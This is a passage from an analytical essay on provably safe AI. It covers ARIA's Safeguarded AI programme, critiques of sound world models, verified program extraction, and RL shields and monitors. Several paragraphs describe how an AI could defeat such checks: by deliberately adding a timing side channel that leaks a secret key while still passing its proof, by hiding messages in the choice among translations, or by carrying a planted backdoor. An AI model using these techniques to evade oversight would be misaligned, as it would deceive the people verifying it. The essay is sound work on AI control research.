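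Bound propagation relies on the same idea, and it fails when the bounds are too loose to prove anything, which is a serious risk here too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by allowing any behaviour in a certain set. If the set includes a student misusing whatever they learn, no useful chemistry tutor can pass, but if it excludes that behaviour, the model is no longer sound. One critic asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and another comment called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

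Ammann's example of a good abstraction shows how large the gap is between a model that works well and one that can support a guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and adding three springs to the simulation made it accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But she notes that nobody has proved a limit on the error of those springs.

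Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker only has to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The attacker's model might also exist only in a network's weights, where people couldn't check it.

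Some of the dispute is about how much the advocates promised. Dickson wrote that they expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper allows probabilistic specifications, so a guarantee can set a limit above zero on the failure rate. He is right about that paper, but Dickson had reason for his reading, since Tegmark said in 2023 that the harm should be "impossible according to the laws of physics." A limit of 1% needs a sound world model as much as a limit of zero does.

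Dickson's last objection applies even to simple rules. Someone who receives a proof about a machine must still check that their machine is the one the proof describes, with the same wiring and no hidden additions. Cryptographic proofs of which computation ran would help for an online service, but he expects physical devices to need continual inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose to verify the hardware too, starting with simple sensors and memory devices that reveal tampering. The password rule therefore also depends on assumptions about the physical world, but these concern a device that people built and can inspect.

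### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into this approach, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple led the programme when it began in 2024. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks from other AI systems, with safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Some of the money was for training specialised AI, and some was for applications in the physical world.

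Both plans have changed. Dalrymple stopped the specialised training shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he would probably have selected none of the teams, because he now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the training went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, the programme's new director, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

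In mid-2026, the toolkit was still being built. ARIA intends it to let many AI agents work on the same models, specifications and proofs at once, while people check the specifications and assumptions. Researchers on one of the earlier application projects, on the supply of medicines, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply chains. They were working with companies to build and test AI systems based on those models. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

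ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and doesn't cite Dickson's argument. Still, the changes move the programme towards software, where world models are simplest and the evidence for verification is strongest. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can help keep hackers out of a helicopter's computers, but not that anyone can prove the helicopter won't crash.

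### Must the program match the network?

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that translates a program from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one. If the old "program" is a neural network, the proof has to cover the network too, so its size again makes the proof difficult. An exactly equivalent program would also have the network's faults, including any undetectable backdoor someone had planted in it.

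If the program only has to meet a safety specification, developers can delete the network, and its size no longer matters. A program proved to meet the specification has none of the faults that the specification excludes, even if the network had them. Suppose a network sorts every list correctly unless the list contains the number 4,711. If an AI system extracts a program from that network and the program provably sorts all lists, the program can't have this fault.

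Suppose the network assesses loan applications, and the specification requires only that no loan exceed a legal limit. If the network rejects everyone from a certain street, the extracted program may do the same and still be proved correct. To prevent this, the people who wrote the specification would have had to think of this fault or of a general rule that excludes it.

An AI system that writes the program could also add a fault on purpose. The specification for the division program allows only one answer, such as q = 3 and r = 2 for 17 and 5, but it doesn't limit the running time. If the program had access to a secret key, it could pause briefly whenever the next bit of the key was 1, and someone who timed it could recover the key. The proof would still be valid, because the program would still divide correctly.

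Unlike division, most tasks have more than one acceptable answer. A paragraph has many good translations, and the choice among them could carry a hidden message. The critic who asked about psychology also asked whether the proposal means using such AI only where people can verify that an answer is the only correct one, and if so, what fraction of economically valuable work that covers. Such tasks would include arithmetic and sorting, but not most of what people ask language models to write.

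### The network has to run first

Deleting the network at the end doesn't solve the problem McCluskey raised. The plan calls for hardware that runs only proved code, but developers have to run a network many times to train it, before it has any knowledge worth extracting. They usually have to run it again to study it, as MIPS does. An exception for training would let the most capable systems run when people understand them least.

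To avoid this problem, McCluskey suggested proving that no information about the network can leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety. The proof would be about the container, so the network inside could remain a black box. In principle, this resembles the password rule. He considered the work well beyond his own abilities but wouldn't bet that it was beyond a future model.

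Such a container would make development harder. If a network fails its safety check, developers will want to test it to find out why, and every result they see is information that has left the container. They might also act on these results, and a proof about the container doesn't cover what they do outside it.

Dalrymple and colleagues avoid much of this problem for AI systems that write proofs. They would train such a system only on mathematics and computer science and let it interact only with a theorem prover, so it would know little about people and have few ways to affect them. But a network meant to discover medicines or translate novels has to learn about the world, so developers can't restrict its training this way.

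A company may not want to give up its trained network for a verified program, because if the program is less capable, the company will lose customers to one that doesn't switch. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supported using AI to develop verified software, but called it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would take away that choice by law. They compare their plan to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. A country that didn't adopt the rule would attract companies that wanted to avoid it, so the plan depends on the kind of agreement that Ammann now considers less likely.

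The incentive is weaker where customers want reliability more than a wide range of abilities. A firewall, for example, doesn't need conversational ability, and its buyers have good reason to prefer one with a proof.

### Checking each action

A compromise is to keep the network without proving it safe, and to verify a small component that checks the actions it proposes. The component lets safe actions through and blocks or replaces the others. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, researchers call this component a shield.

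Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues tested the idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). In one of their simulations, a learner controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and at any time up to 1 litre a second may flow out. Each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres before the learner can close it again, and closing it can cost up to 3. A shield can keep the tank safe with these rules:

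- Allow the valve to open only below 94 litres, and to close only above 3 litres.
- Once three seconds have passed, close the valve at 98 litres or more, and open it at 1 litre or less.

The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and holds for any choice the learner might make, so it would be no longer for a network with a trillion parameters than for one with ten. A backdoor in the network couldn't make the tank overflow. The shield also works during training, while the learner is still making mistakes. The shield partly answers McCluskey's objection, although the hardware would have to accept an unproved network as long as a proved shield controlled its actions.

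The guarantee depends on the flow rates. If a worn valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield also doesn't stop the learner from wasting energy. A tank with one valve and known limits is about as simple as a physical system can be.

Ammann describes a more flexible arrangement with two controllers. The main one can be a network that nobody understands, and the backup is simpler and more cautious. Before each action, a checker establishes that the backup could still bring the system to safety over the next few steps, so the checker never has to predict far ahead. A monitor also compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to the backup if they differ. In the tank example, the monitor would detect the level rising by more than 2 litres a second.

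The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. The critic who called useful models "risible" liked the monitor but went too far in writing that it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. Even with the monitor, if the valve fails when the tank is almost full, the backup may not have enough time to act, and a proof based on the old flow rates can't rule that out.

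Tegmark and Omohundro propose a related check that requires even an AI system nobody understands to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends. The action goes ahead only if a proof checker accepts the proof. This proof can be much shorter than one about the network, because it concerns a single action in a known situation. For the valve, one line is enough. But a chatbot's action is text, and its effects depend on who reads it and what they do next. To prove that the text is safe, the AI would need the same model of biology and people that the specification about pathogens requires.
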